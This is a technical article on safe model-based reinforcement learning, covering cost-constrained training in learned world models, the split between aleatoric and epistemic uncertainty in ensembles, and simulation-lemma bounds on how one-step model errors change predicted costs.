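# Epistemic uncertainty and world-model error in safe reinforcement learning

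## Training a safe policy on data from a learned world model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the task. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, which training adjusts to increase the total reward. Engineers have trained racing drones and walking robots this way, mostly in hand-built physics simulators. Training on real hardware takes a great many trials, and an untrained policy makes mistakes that can break the machine or injure people nearby.

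Safe reinforcement learning looks for policies that do the task while keeping safety failures rare. One family of methods runs most of the trials in a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state, and often the reward and cost, from a state and an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys a literature that also uses the term for general-purpose simulators and, more contentiously, for video generators. In reinforcement learning, it usually means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Safety also requires predicting costs, and *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a cost predictor in its definition.

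### Reward, cost and the cost limit

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened before. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $C(s,a)$, a non-negative number that the designer attaches to unsafe events, and a cost limit $d$. In the form that Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, use, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

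$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^{t}\,C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$, both in $[0, 1)$, give later steps less weight. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an accident 100 steps ahead counts 0.37 times as much as one now.

A limit on expected cost constrains only an average, so it doesn't rule out failures. Suppose every step in an unsafe state costs 1, without discounting, and the limit is 25 per run. A policy with 39 clean runs and one run of 1,000 unsafe steps meets that limit exactly. A small enough limit also gives a useful bound on the probability of failure. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the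 expected number of visits to unsafe states. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 therefore keeps failures to at most one run in a hundred. Discounting loosens this bound. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the same limit would allow a single unsafe step at time 100 in 2.7% of runs.

Designers can set stricter constraints than a budget on expected cost. They can cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, require the total cost to stay under the limit with probability one, or impose a limit at every step. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) considers a budget that holds only in expectation insufficient in many scenarios. Such a budget is still one of the most popular choices, and Wachi and colleagues give a practical reason: expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same algorithms can estimate both.

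The expectation in the constraint also depends on which transition probabilities generate the states. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by requiring the expected cost to stay below the limit under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. If $p$ denotes the true transition probabilities and $\hat p$ those of the world model, training inside the model enforces $J_c(\pi,\hat p)\le d$. Real-world safety requires $J_c(\pi,p)\le d$, but a developer who has only the model cannot calculate $J_c(\pi,p)$.

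### One cycle of Dyna-style training

Frauenknecht and colleagues classify methods by how they use a world model. Planning methods search the model for good action sequences when choosing an action, analytic gradient methods differentiate through predicted trajectories, and value expansion methods use predictions to improve estimates of future reward. Dyna-style training, named after an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, uses the model to generate training data. Each training cycle has five steps.

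1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and the developer records every transition: state, action, next state, reward and cost.
2. The developer fits the world model to all transitions recorded so far.
3. The policy then acts in the model. It picks an action, the model predicts the next state, the policy picks another action in the predicted state, and so on. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a synthetic rollout.
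4. The critic, a learned function that estimates the future reward or future cost of an action in a state, updates on the synthetic rollouts, usually mixed with real data. The policy shifts towards actions with high estimated reward, as far as the estimated cost allows.
5. The new policy goes back to the real environment and collects the data for the next cycle.

Frauenknecht and colleagues describe how the Mini Wheelbot, a unicycle robot with fast, unstable dynamics, learned to race in this way. The policy controls the robot's motor torques directly. In each round, data from the robot went to a laptop, a computing cluster ran many copies of the retrained model in parallel, and the new policy went back onto the robot. After 11 minutes of real-world interaction, the policy substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a nonlinear model.

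Eleven minutes is very little compared with the five million environment steps that each algorithm received in the simulated benchmark comparison by Latyshev and colleagues, which would take about 23 hours at 60 decisions per second. Needing fewer real trials is one attraction for safety, because a policy that practises less in reality has fewer chances to fail there. The other is that a developer can find out whether an action leads to failure by running synthetic rollouts, without any risk, as Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. A critic needs examples of failure to estimate which states precede it, and a model can supply thousands of them in an afternoon.

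All of this assumes that simulated failures occur where real ones would. Eisele and colleagues note that a learned model is typically unreliable outside its training data, and Wang and colleagues observe that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. A trained policy can retain biases from the model's rollouts even if it never queries the model again. Policy updates also favour whatever scores well in the model, whether the score is accurate or results from a prediction error. This is known as model exploitation, in which the policy uses model errors to score well in the world model while doing worse in reality.

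### A cart that brakes too late

For example, a cart rolls at 2 m/s towards the edge of a platform and must stop before it. With full braking, its stopping distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between wheels and floor, and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². All the stops in the data were on dry floor, where the friction coefficient is 0.5 and the stopping distance is about 0.41 m. One stretch of floor along the edge is wet, which lowers the coefficient to 0.2 and increases the distance to about 1.02 m.

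The state is the cart's position and speed, and the action is the braking force. Going over the edge incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run. The world model has no data from the wet stretch but can still make predictions there. Suppose it applies the dry friction there too. The reward favours fast driving, so the policy learns to brake later, until it starts braking only 0.5 m from the edge. In the model, the cart always stops 9 cm short of the edge, even on the wet stretch, so the predicted cost is zero.

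On the wet stretch, the cart is still moving at about 1.4 m/s when it reaches the edge. If one approach in ten ends there, the true undiscounted expected cost is 0.1, ten times a limit of 0.01. More synthetic rollouts would not reveal the error, because each one makes the same assumption about friction.

When the cart on the wet floor is half a metre from the platform's edge and moving at 2 m/s, it has incurred no cost, but no braking force can keep it from going over. Eisele and colleagues call a state "viable" if some policy can keep the system safe from there with high probability over a chosen horizon. The cart leaves the viable states roughly half a metre before it begins to brake, and a critic can detect this only if its training data contain the right stopping distance.

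### Randomness, ignorance and ensembles

A prediction of where the cart will stop has two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data is collected. For example, grit under the wheels may shift each stop by a centimetre, and recording a thousand stops does not make the next one less variable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge of the environment. The friction of the wet stretch is fixed but nobody has measured it, so more relevant data would reduce this uncertainty.

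Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. A person who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about how a coin will land, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

The word "relevant" matters in the definition of epistemic uncertainty because data about one situation may not reduce uncertainty about another. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem with two locations in which unlimited data from one location leave the uncertainty about the other unchanged, while a single observation at the other location removes it. The cart's situation is similar. Another thousand dry stops would refine the estimate of dry friction but would not reduce the uncertainty about the wet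 stretch. One braking test there would remove most of it.

A single neural network's prediction does not indicate how much data supports it. The common remedy is a probabilistic ensemble, in which the developer trains several networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Each network outputs the mean and covariance of a normal distribution over the next state. The covariances represent aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread among the networks' predictions, called ensemble disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty. The total variance decomposes exactly into these two parts. The networks' means nearly coincide where data are plentiful, because the networks have nearly the same evidence, but tend to drift apart where data are missing, because each network extrapolates in its own way.

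Ideally, all the networks would predict about 0.41 m for the cart on dry floor and disagree widely on the wet stretch, but nothing guarantees this. If every network applies the dry-floor friction to the wet stretch, they all wrongly predict 0.41 m there. Young proves that under some training regimes, disagreement shrinks to zero while the epistemic uncertainty does not change.

Even so, accounting for the spread helps keep a policy within its cost limit. Vignola and colleagues tested this in simulation on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. One version of their algorithm enforced the cost limit in every model in a plausible set, and another enforced it only in the average model. The first version stayed within the limit throughout training, while the second violated it in both tasks. These experiments used Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with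 built-in uncertainty estimates, instead of neural networks. The same group used ensembles on a real remote-controlled race car, where relying on the average estimate also led to higher costs during training.

### The conflict between accuracy and safety

Collecting data on the wet stretch would be the obvious fix for the cart, but Latyshev and colleagues point out that an accurate world model requires encounters with potentially unsafe states, while avoiding unsafe states perfectly requires complete prior knowledge of the hazards. The constrained Markov decision process offers a compromise, because a limit above zero permits some violations during training, but they note that the same allowance caps how safe the final policy can be. They concede that their proposed algorithm, SPOWL, may violate its constraints early in training. According to Vignola and colleagues, many methods for constrained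 Markov decision processes ensure safety only once training has converged.

For the cart, the conflict is real but somewhat narrower than it sounds, because the developer can collect the missing data from the wet stretch without a single fall. At 0.5 m/s a stop on the wet floor takes about 6 cm, so a slow braking test that begins half a metre from the edge would end safely for any friction above roughly 0.03. The developer still has to assume that the friction is no lower than that, and that a measurement at 0.5 m/s carries over to 2 m/s, which the braking formula guarantees but a neural network does not. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Their method starts with a prior model, a bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every dynamics the bound allows.

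Anyone training or evaluating such a policy therefore starts by separating lack of knowledge from randomness, since only lack of knowledge calls for new data. The next step is to calculate how one-step errors compound along a rollout and change the predicted cost, and how policy training makes them worse. The developer can then measure what the world model does not know, decide where synthetic rollouts may start and stop, and build caution into the predicted costs. Meanwhile, real data collection has to continue with a model that is still wrong in places. Diagnosis and testing come last, before anyone relies on the policy near a real edge.

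## Separating lack of knowledge from randomness

A probabilistic ensemble of $E$ networks gives $E$ normal distributions for the same next state. A common way to get a single prediction is to pick one network at random and draw the next state from its distribution. The overall prediction is then an equal mixture of all $E$ distributions, which is how Frauenknecht and colleagues write it. The total variance of this mixture can be large either because the networks predict a noisy environment or because they disagree about a predictable one. A short calculation splits the variance into a part due to noise and a part due to disagreement.

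Take one state variable $x$, for which network $e$ predicts the mean $\mu_e$ and the variance $\sigma_e^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. A variance is the expected square minus the square of the mean, so the expected square of $x$ under network $e$ is $\sigma_e^2+\mu_e^2$. Averaging this over the networks and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the variance of the mixture:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(\sigma_e^2+\mu_e^2\big)-\bar\mu^2=\underbrace{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sigma_e^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

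This is the law of total variance, and its second part measures disagreement within the ensemble. With several state variables, covariance matrices replace the variances. The equation holds for any set of networks, even if they predict poorly, so it doesn't guarantee that the two parts measure randomness and ignorance.

### Two predictions with the same total variance

Suppose a drone hovers near a wall, and five networks predict how many metres it will drift towards the wall in the next second. In Case A the air is gusty, and the networks give similar estimates of how gusty it is. In Case B a steady air current blows towards the wall, but the data contain no measurement of its strength, so each network extrapolates differently.

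| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means (m) | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0.4, 1.6 |
| Variance that each network predicts (m²) | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the variances: aleatoric part | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the means: epistemic part | 0.004 | 0.244 |
| Total variance | 0.254 | 0.254 |

In both cases the average prediction is 1.0 m and the standard deviation is about 0.50 m. A developer who has only these two numbers, and treats the mixture as a normal distribution, would calculate in both cases that the drone has to start about 2.17 m from the wall to keep 99% of one-second drifts short of it.

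In Case A, the policy needs the wide margin because more data would not remove the gusts. Unlimited further data could remove only the epistemic 0.004, which would shorten the safe distance by less than a centimetre.

In Case B, measuring the drift would help more than widening the margin. If one of the networks is right, the drift varies by only 0.1 m from second to second, and a developer who knows its mean needs a margin of only 0.23 m beyond it. Measuring the drift for one second, far from the wall, would distinguish a weak current (0.4 or 0.5 m) from a strong one (1.5 or 1.6 m). Without that measurement, even 2.17 m may be too little, because all five networks could be wrong and the current could carry the drone 3 m. The policy should keep the drone away from such a place until someone has measured the drift there.

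The drone also fails differently in the two cases. Suppose it starts each second 1.3 m from the wall. In Case A it hits the wall in about 28% of those seconds. In Case B it hits the wall more than 97% of the time if the current is strong, and less than 0.2% of the time otherwise. The average collision probability over the five networks is about 40%, which is far from the true rate whichever network is right.

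In *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) tested the "stay away" response on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They deleted every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6° to one side, trained an ensemble on the rest, and penalised action sequences for which the predicted states varied widely. The agent then spent less time in the deleted region, although nobody had marked it as unsafe. It also earned less reward, and the size of the penalty controlled the trade-off.

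### How a rollout turns ignorance into noise

A synthetic rollout chains many predictions, so it matters whether the same network makes all of them. According to *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025), most recent model-based methods draw a new network at every step.

Suppose the drone flies for $T$ seconds without correcting its position, so that the drifts add up, and each second's drift has the same distribution wherever the drone is. Let $\sigma_a^2$ be the aleatoric and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ the epistemic variance of one second's drift. In the real environment, where the mean drift is fixed, the total drift has variance $T\sigma_a^2$. In rollouts, this variance is $T\sigma_a^2+T\sigma_\epsilon^2$ if a new network is drawn each second and $T\sigma_a^2+T^2\sigma_\epsilon^2$ if one network is kept throughout.

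The square appears because a fixed unknown, such as the current's strength or a floor's friction, pushes every step in the same direction, so its contribution to the standard deviation grows in proportion to $T$. Independent gusts partly cancel, so their contribution grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$. After ten seconds, the variances are as follows.

| Variance of the total drift after 10 s (m²) | Case A | Case B |
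|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Rollouts with a new network each second | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Rollouts with one network throughout | 2.9 | 24.5 |

Drawing a new network each second makes the two cases identical. In Case B, it overstates the real randomness by a factor of 25 and understates how uncertain the developer should be about the drone's final position by a factor of almost ten. A policy trained on these rollouts encounters gusts that don't exist and almost never a steady strong current. Two of the five networks predict a strong current, so it lasts from start to finish in 40% of rollouts that keep one network, but in only about one in 9,500 rollouts that draw a new network each second.

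In experiments on a one-dimensional random walk, Frauenknecht and colleagues found that rollouts with a new network at each step significantly overestimated the system's randomness. Their 2025 paper reports that such rollouts can harm policy learning after a few steps. It introduces Infoprop, a rollout method that estimates and removes the added randomness.

Radic Webster and Flach instead used the same network throughout each rollout. They acknowledge that this does not fully separate the two uncertainties, because each simulated state still contains the noise that its network predicts. A cleaner estimate first averages the states from each network and then measures how much these averages differ.

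### RAZER and the evidence from planning

The best-known experimental argument for separation comes from Vlastelica, Blases and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*. Their planner, RAZER, extends an earlier method called PETS, which samples many action sequences, predicts their outcomes with an ensemble and looks for the lowest average cost. RAZER adds three terms to this cost:

- a penalty that grows with the predicted noise;
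- a bonus for action sequences on which the networks disagree, which sends the agent to places where it lacks data;
- a large charge when the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a threshold.

Noise raises the planning cost and disagreement lowers it, so the planner needs separate estimates of the two, not just the total variance. To show why this matters, the group built a maze in which an agent has to cross lava by one of three bridges. The longest has walls, a shorter one has none, and random side winds blow across the shortest. PETS found a way over the shorter bridge without walls and explored little else, while RAZER with its disagreement bonus covered much more of the maze. A bonus on the total variance would keep drawing the agent to the windy bridge, because the wind stays unpredictable however often the agent crosses. Disagreement about the wind shrinks as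 the data accumulate, so the disagreement bonus shrinks too.

For the risk test, both planners used the same model, trained on data from a run with the bonus. PETS reached the goal in 58% of runs. RAZER reached it in up to 96%, depending on the weight of the noise penalty. When the weight was too high, the agent was so cautious that it moved slowly.

These results are good evidence that penalising predicted noise helps, but weaker evidence that separating it from lack of knowledge helps, because the baseline, PETS, penalises neither. A comparison with a planner that penalised the total variance would have tested this more directly. In two of the four tasks, RAZER also planned with noisy copies of the true simulator, so those tasks involved no ignorance about the dynamics.

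RAZER computes its penalty for entering forbidden regions from the full predictive distribution, without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Vlastelica and colleagues consider separation unnecessary and undesirable there. A collision does the same damage whether a random gust or an unmeasured current caused it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also note that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that is forced to decide. The separation matters more for choosing what to do before the next decision, such as whether to collect data.

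RAZER also rewards disagreement, while Radic Webster and Flach penalise it. The bonus makes sense during data collection, and the penalty when the model will receive no more data. In safe reinforcement learning, the bonus is risky because the places without data may be the dangerous ones. RAZER therefore depends on a separate penalty for forbidden regions to limit where the bonus leads the agent.

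The 2025 paper on Infoprop offers newer evidence from Dyna-style training. Removing epistemic uncertainty from the rollouts allowed them to run much longer, and the resulting algorithm reached state-of-the-art performance on common simulated control tasks. However, Infoprop also stops rollouts once too much error has accumulated, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Performance was measured by reward, so the results also do not show how much the separation reduces safety failures.

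### When the two estimates measure something else

The aleatoric estimate depends on how a network learns its variance. Training usually minimises the average of

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

over the recorded transitions. For a group of similar states and actions, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero shows that the best variance is the average of $(x-\mu)^2$, the squared prediction error. If $m$ is the true mean and $\sigma_{\text{true}}^2$ the real noise, this average is $\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+(m-\mu)^2$ when data are plentiful. Any persistent error in the predicted mean therefore enters the variance as if it were noise.

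This can happen even where the environment has no noise. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, studied the DeepMind Control Suite, whose simulated control tasks have deterministic physics. They point out that a network that predicts a variance represents regions with limited or conflicting data as random. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, the networks predicted a high variance when they learned the change in the state, and a much lower one when they learned the next state directly. The environment was the same in both cases, so its randomness cannot explain the difference. The comparison shows a single training run, but such an effect is expected from the formula above.

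Scarce data can also cause the opposite error. A network that memorises its few training transitions has prediction errors near zero on them, so it predicts too little noise.

Hidden state also looks like randomness. Suppose a ventilation fan runs during half of the drone's flights, and the drone has no sensor for it. The drone drifts 1.5 m every second with the fan on and 0.5 m with it off. The mean is 1.0 m and the variance is 0.25, so a well-trained ensemble would produce much the same prediction as in Case A. More flights of the same kind would leave the variance at 0.25, while a sensor on the fan would reduce it to zero. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both uncertainties, notes that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can also resolve apparent noise by tracking hidden variables.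 For example, a world model with memory could infer from the first second's drift whether the fan is on.

The fan is more dangerous than the gusts it resembles because it stays on or off for the whole flight. After ten seconds the drone has drifted either 5 m or 15 m, a standard deviation of 5 m. Rollouts from the Case A ensemble give a standard deviation of about 1.6 m when they pick a new network each second and 1.7 m when they use one network throughout. Both estimates are too low because every network models the fan as independent noise at each step.

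A model class may also be unable to represent the truth. Suppose now that the drone's drift in metres equals the square of the fan's setting, and that the world model can fit only a straight line with one constant variance. With unlimited data from settings spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is the setting minus 1/6, and the average squared error is 1/180. Every network in the ensemble converges to this line, so they agree everywhere. At setting 2 the ensemble predicts a drift of 1.83 m with a standard deviation of 0.07 m, but the drone drifts 4 m. Neither term of the variance formula measures that error.

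*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) names the two sources of error in such a prediction. "Approximation uncertainty" is about how close the fitted model is to the best one in its class, and "model uncertainty" is about how far that best model is from the truth. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third kind, which it calls ontological, about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate.

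Within the range of the data, the predicted variance can still give some warning of a poor fit. Experiments in *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) suggest that a learned variance can reveal errors from an inadequate model class, while estimates of parameter uncertainty do not reliably do so. The paper recommends combining the two. The argument for Infoprop rules out the problem by assuming that, wherever the method uses the model, the networks do not underestimate the noise and their average error is negligible. The straight line violates the second condition even between settings 0 and 1, where it is off by up to 0.17 m.

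### Objections to the two-way division

The drone's fan illustrates a long-standing objection to the distinction, which is that installing a sensor makes irreducible uncertainty reducible. In 2009 the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen concluded that the modeller chooses whether to label an uncertainty reducible or irreducible, and that the label only shows which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, take up this argument and add that the formal definitions in the literature contradict each other.

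One of their examples is a learner that has narrowed an outcome down to two possible models, "never happens" and "always happens". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of remaining models. The first definition seems more useful for safety, because the two models make opposite predictions about whether an action leads to a crash.

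The definitions also conflict over errors from an inadequate model class. These errors remain even with unlimited data, so some researchers count them as aleatoric. Others, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, point out that a stronger model class can reduce them, which would make them epistemic.

Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a more practical problem: aleatoric and epistemic estimates can rank inputs in much the same order. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two estimates for twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so separating them added little information. Those experiments used classifiers, and the correlation in a world model may differ. Still, anyone who plans to respond differently to the two estimates should first check that they differ on the task at hand.

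Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and measure it by how much the plausible models disagree. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure, because models can disagree about a place that the training data never cover, and more of the same data would not settle the disagreement. He proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. The boundary between the last two is gradual. If only one transition in a thousand comes from the place in question, a developer needs roughly a thousand times as many transitions as they would by testing there directly.

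More of the same data can even slightly increase epistemic uncertainty about points outside it. In one of Young's simulations, the uncertainty at one such point rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (a unit of information) as the sample size grew from 2 to 32.

Young argues that reducibility depends on where the data come from even if "reducible" is read less literally, to mean reducible in principle by some data. He adds that systems in use often follow the literal definition, responding to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same distribution. Dyna-style training can easily do this too, because its real data come from wherever the current policy goes. In Case B, for example, a policy that avoids the air current will never collect data on it, however long it flies.

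*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes replacing the division altogether. Researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities, including the spread of the data, the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, and the average uncertainty of the present models. The usual formulas only estimate how much uncertainty further data would remove, and the estimates can be far off even in very simple problems where the calculations are exact. The paper also warns that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, so tests against outside data are essential.

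The proposed alternative starts from a decision and the loss from a wrong choice. It defines uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available action. If the loss is squared prediction error, this uncertainty is the variance. The reducible part is the amount by which new data are expected to lower that loss. It has a definite value only once the developer has specified how those data will be collected.

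Kirchhof and colleagues are less radical and would keep both words as rough labels, provided that researchers say each time exactly what they mean and which task the estimate serves. That is probably enough for a world model, as long as researchers who call uncertainty "epistemic" also state which data would reduce it. The decision-based view helps check whether those data are worth collecting. At 5 m from the wall, none of the five networks in Case B predicts a collision in the next second, so measuring the current would not change the predicted cost of that second. At 1.3 m, the same measurement would show whether a collision is almost certain or almost impossible.

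## Calculating how one-step errors change a predicted cost

A cost limit applies to a whole run, but developers usually measure a world model's error one step at a time. They therefore have to work out how far the predicted cost $J_c(\pi,\hat p)$ can be from the real cost $J_c(\pi,p)$ when every one-step prediction is slightly wrong. The standard tool is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in their 2002 work on exploration.

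### Total variation distance

The lemma measures one-step error by the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state:

$$D_{TV}(p,\hat p)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|\,p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big| .$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It also equals the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the distance is 0.01 and the model predicts a 2% chance of a collision at the next step, the real chance is between 1% and 3%.

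Some papers leave out the factor ½, so their errors are twice as large for the same pair of distributions. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) both state the lemma that way. All figures below include the ½.

The same prediction error can produce a much larger total variation distance when the environment is less noisy. Suppose a model's mean prediction of a drone's drift is off by 10 cm. In gusty air, where the drift has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the total variation distance is about 0.08. In a steadier wind, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, it is 0.38. If the environment has no noise, even an error of one millimetre gives the maximum distance of 1.

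### The simulation lemma for costs

Suppose the developer knows the cost function, each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, and the total variation distance is at most $e$ for every state and action. Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted cost of following the policy from state $s$ in the real environment, and $\hat V(s)$ the same quantity in the model. In each case, the cost from $s$ is the cost of the present step plus $\gamma$ times the expected cost from the next state. The present step costs the same in both, so it cancels in the difference:

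$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}\hat V(s')\Big].$$

Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}V(s')$ separates the error of this step from the errors of later steps:

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}V(s')}_{\text{error of this step}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)}_{\text{errors of later steps}}\Big].$$

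The function $V$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. At worst, the model moves a share $e$ of the probability from the most expensive next states to the cheapest ones, or the other way round, which changes the average by at most $e\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The part for later steps is at most $\Delta$, the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state. Therefore $\Delta\le\gamma e\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

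$$\big|J_c(\pi,p)-J_c(\pi,\hat p)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,e\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. It appears twice because the model can mispredict any of those steps, and each error can affect the cost of every later step.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$, the bound is $9{,}900\,e$. A one-step error of 0.001 allows the predicted cost to be off by up to 9.9, and a one-step error of 0.01 allows it to be off by up to 99. The discounted cost can never exceed 100, so at an error of 0.01 the bound is almost useless to the developer. For the bound to fall below a cost limit of 0.01, $e$ would have to be about one in a million.

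The requirement is easier to meet if a failure costs 1 and ends the run, as in the cart example. The total cost is then at most 1, so the same derivation gives a bound of $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, or $99\,e$. For a limit of 0.01, $e$ must still be at most about one in ten thousand.

If the developer also has to learn the cost function, and the learned function's predictions are off by at most $e_c$ per step, the bound grows by $e_c/(1-\gamma)$. This term has only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because a wrong cost prediction does not change where the system goes next. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost error of at most 0.01 per step adds 1 to the bound.

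### When real and simulated trajectories part

Part of the bound's looseness comes from the derivation. One can imagine running a real and a simulated trajectory side by side from the same starting state, and drawing their next states so that they coincide as often as possible. The two distributions overlap by at least $1-e$, so the trajectories stay together at each step with at least that probability. The chance that they have parted by step $t$ is therefore at most

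$$1-(1-e)^t .$$

For $e=0.01$ and $t=100$, this is 63%. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler bound, the number of steps times the error, capped at 1. For the same values, this bound is 100%.

As Lobel and Parr show, the usual proof of the simulation lemma lets the model misplace a fresh share $e$ of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than the whole. If instead the extra cost starts only once the trajectories have parted, and is at most $c_{\max}$ per step from then on, the bound becomes

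$$c_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-e)^t\big)=c_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}\right).$$

| One-step error $e$ | Chance of having parted by step 100, at most | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 99 | 49.7 |

The last two columns give the largest possible error in the discounted cost, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$.

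Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches their bound, so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. With costs in place of rewards, the example has a safe state and an unsafe state, which costs 1 per step and has no exit. The real system moves from safe to unsafe with probability 0.01 at each step, but the training data contain no such transition. The model therefore predicts that the system stays safe forever at zero cost, when the real cost is 49.7. This error can occur in practice, because a developer who records 100 steps from the safe state has a 37% chance of never seeing the transition.

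### Errors measured as distances

Total variation distance is the same for a predicted position that is 1 mm off as for one that is 10 m off if neither predicted distribution overlaps with the real one. For robots, calculating how far apart the real and simulated states can drift is often more informative.

Let $f$ be the real next-state function and $\hat f$ the learned one, both without noise, and let both systems receive the same actions. Suppose each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\hat f$ multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$ per step. If the real state $s_k$ and the simulated state $\hat s_k$ are a distance $d_k$ apart, then one step later

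$$d_{k+1}\le\underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k)-\hat f(s_k,a_k)\|}_{\le\,L\,d_k}+\underbrace{\|\hat f(s_k,a_k)-f(s_k,a_k)\|}_{\le\,\varepsilon},$$

so that after $k$ steps $d_k\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1})$. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives this proof.

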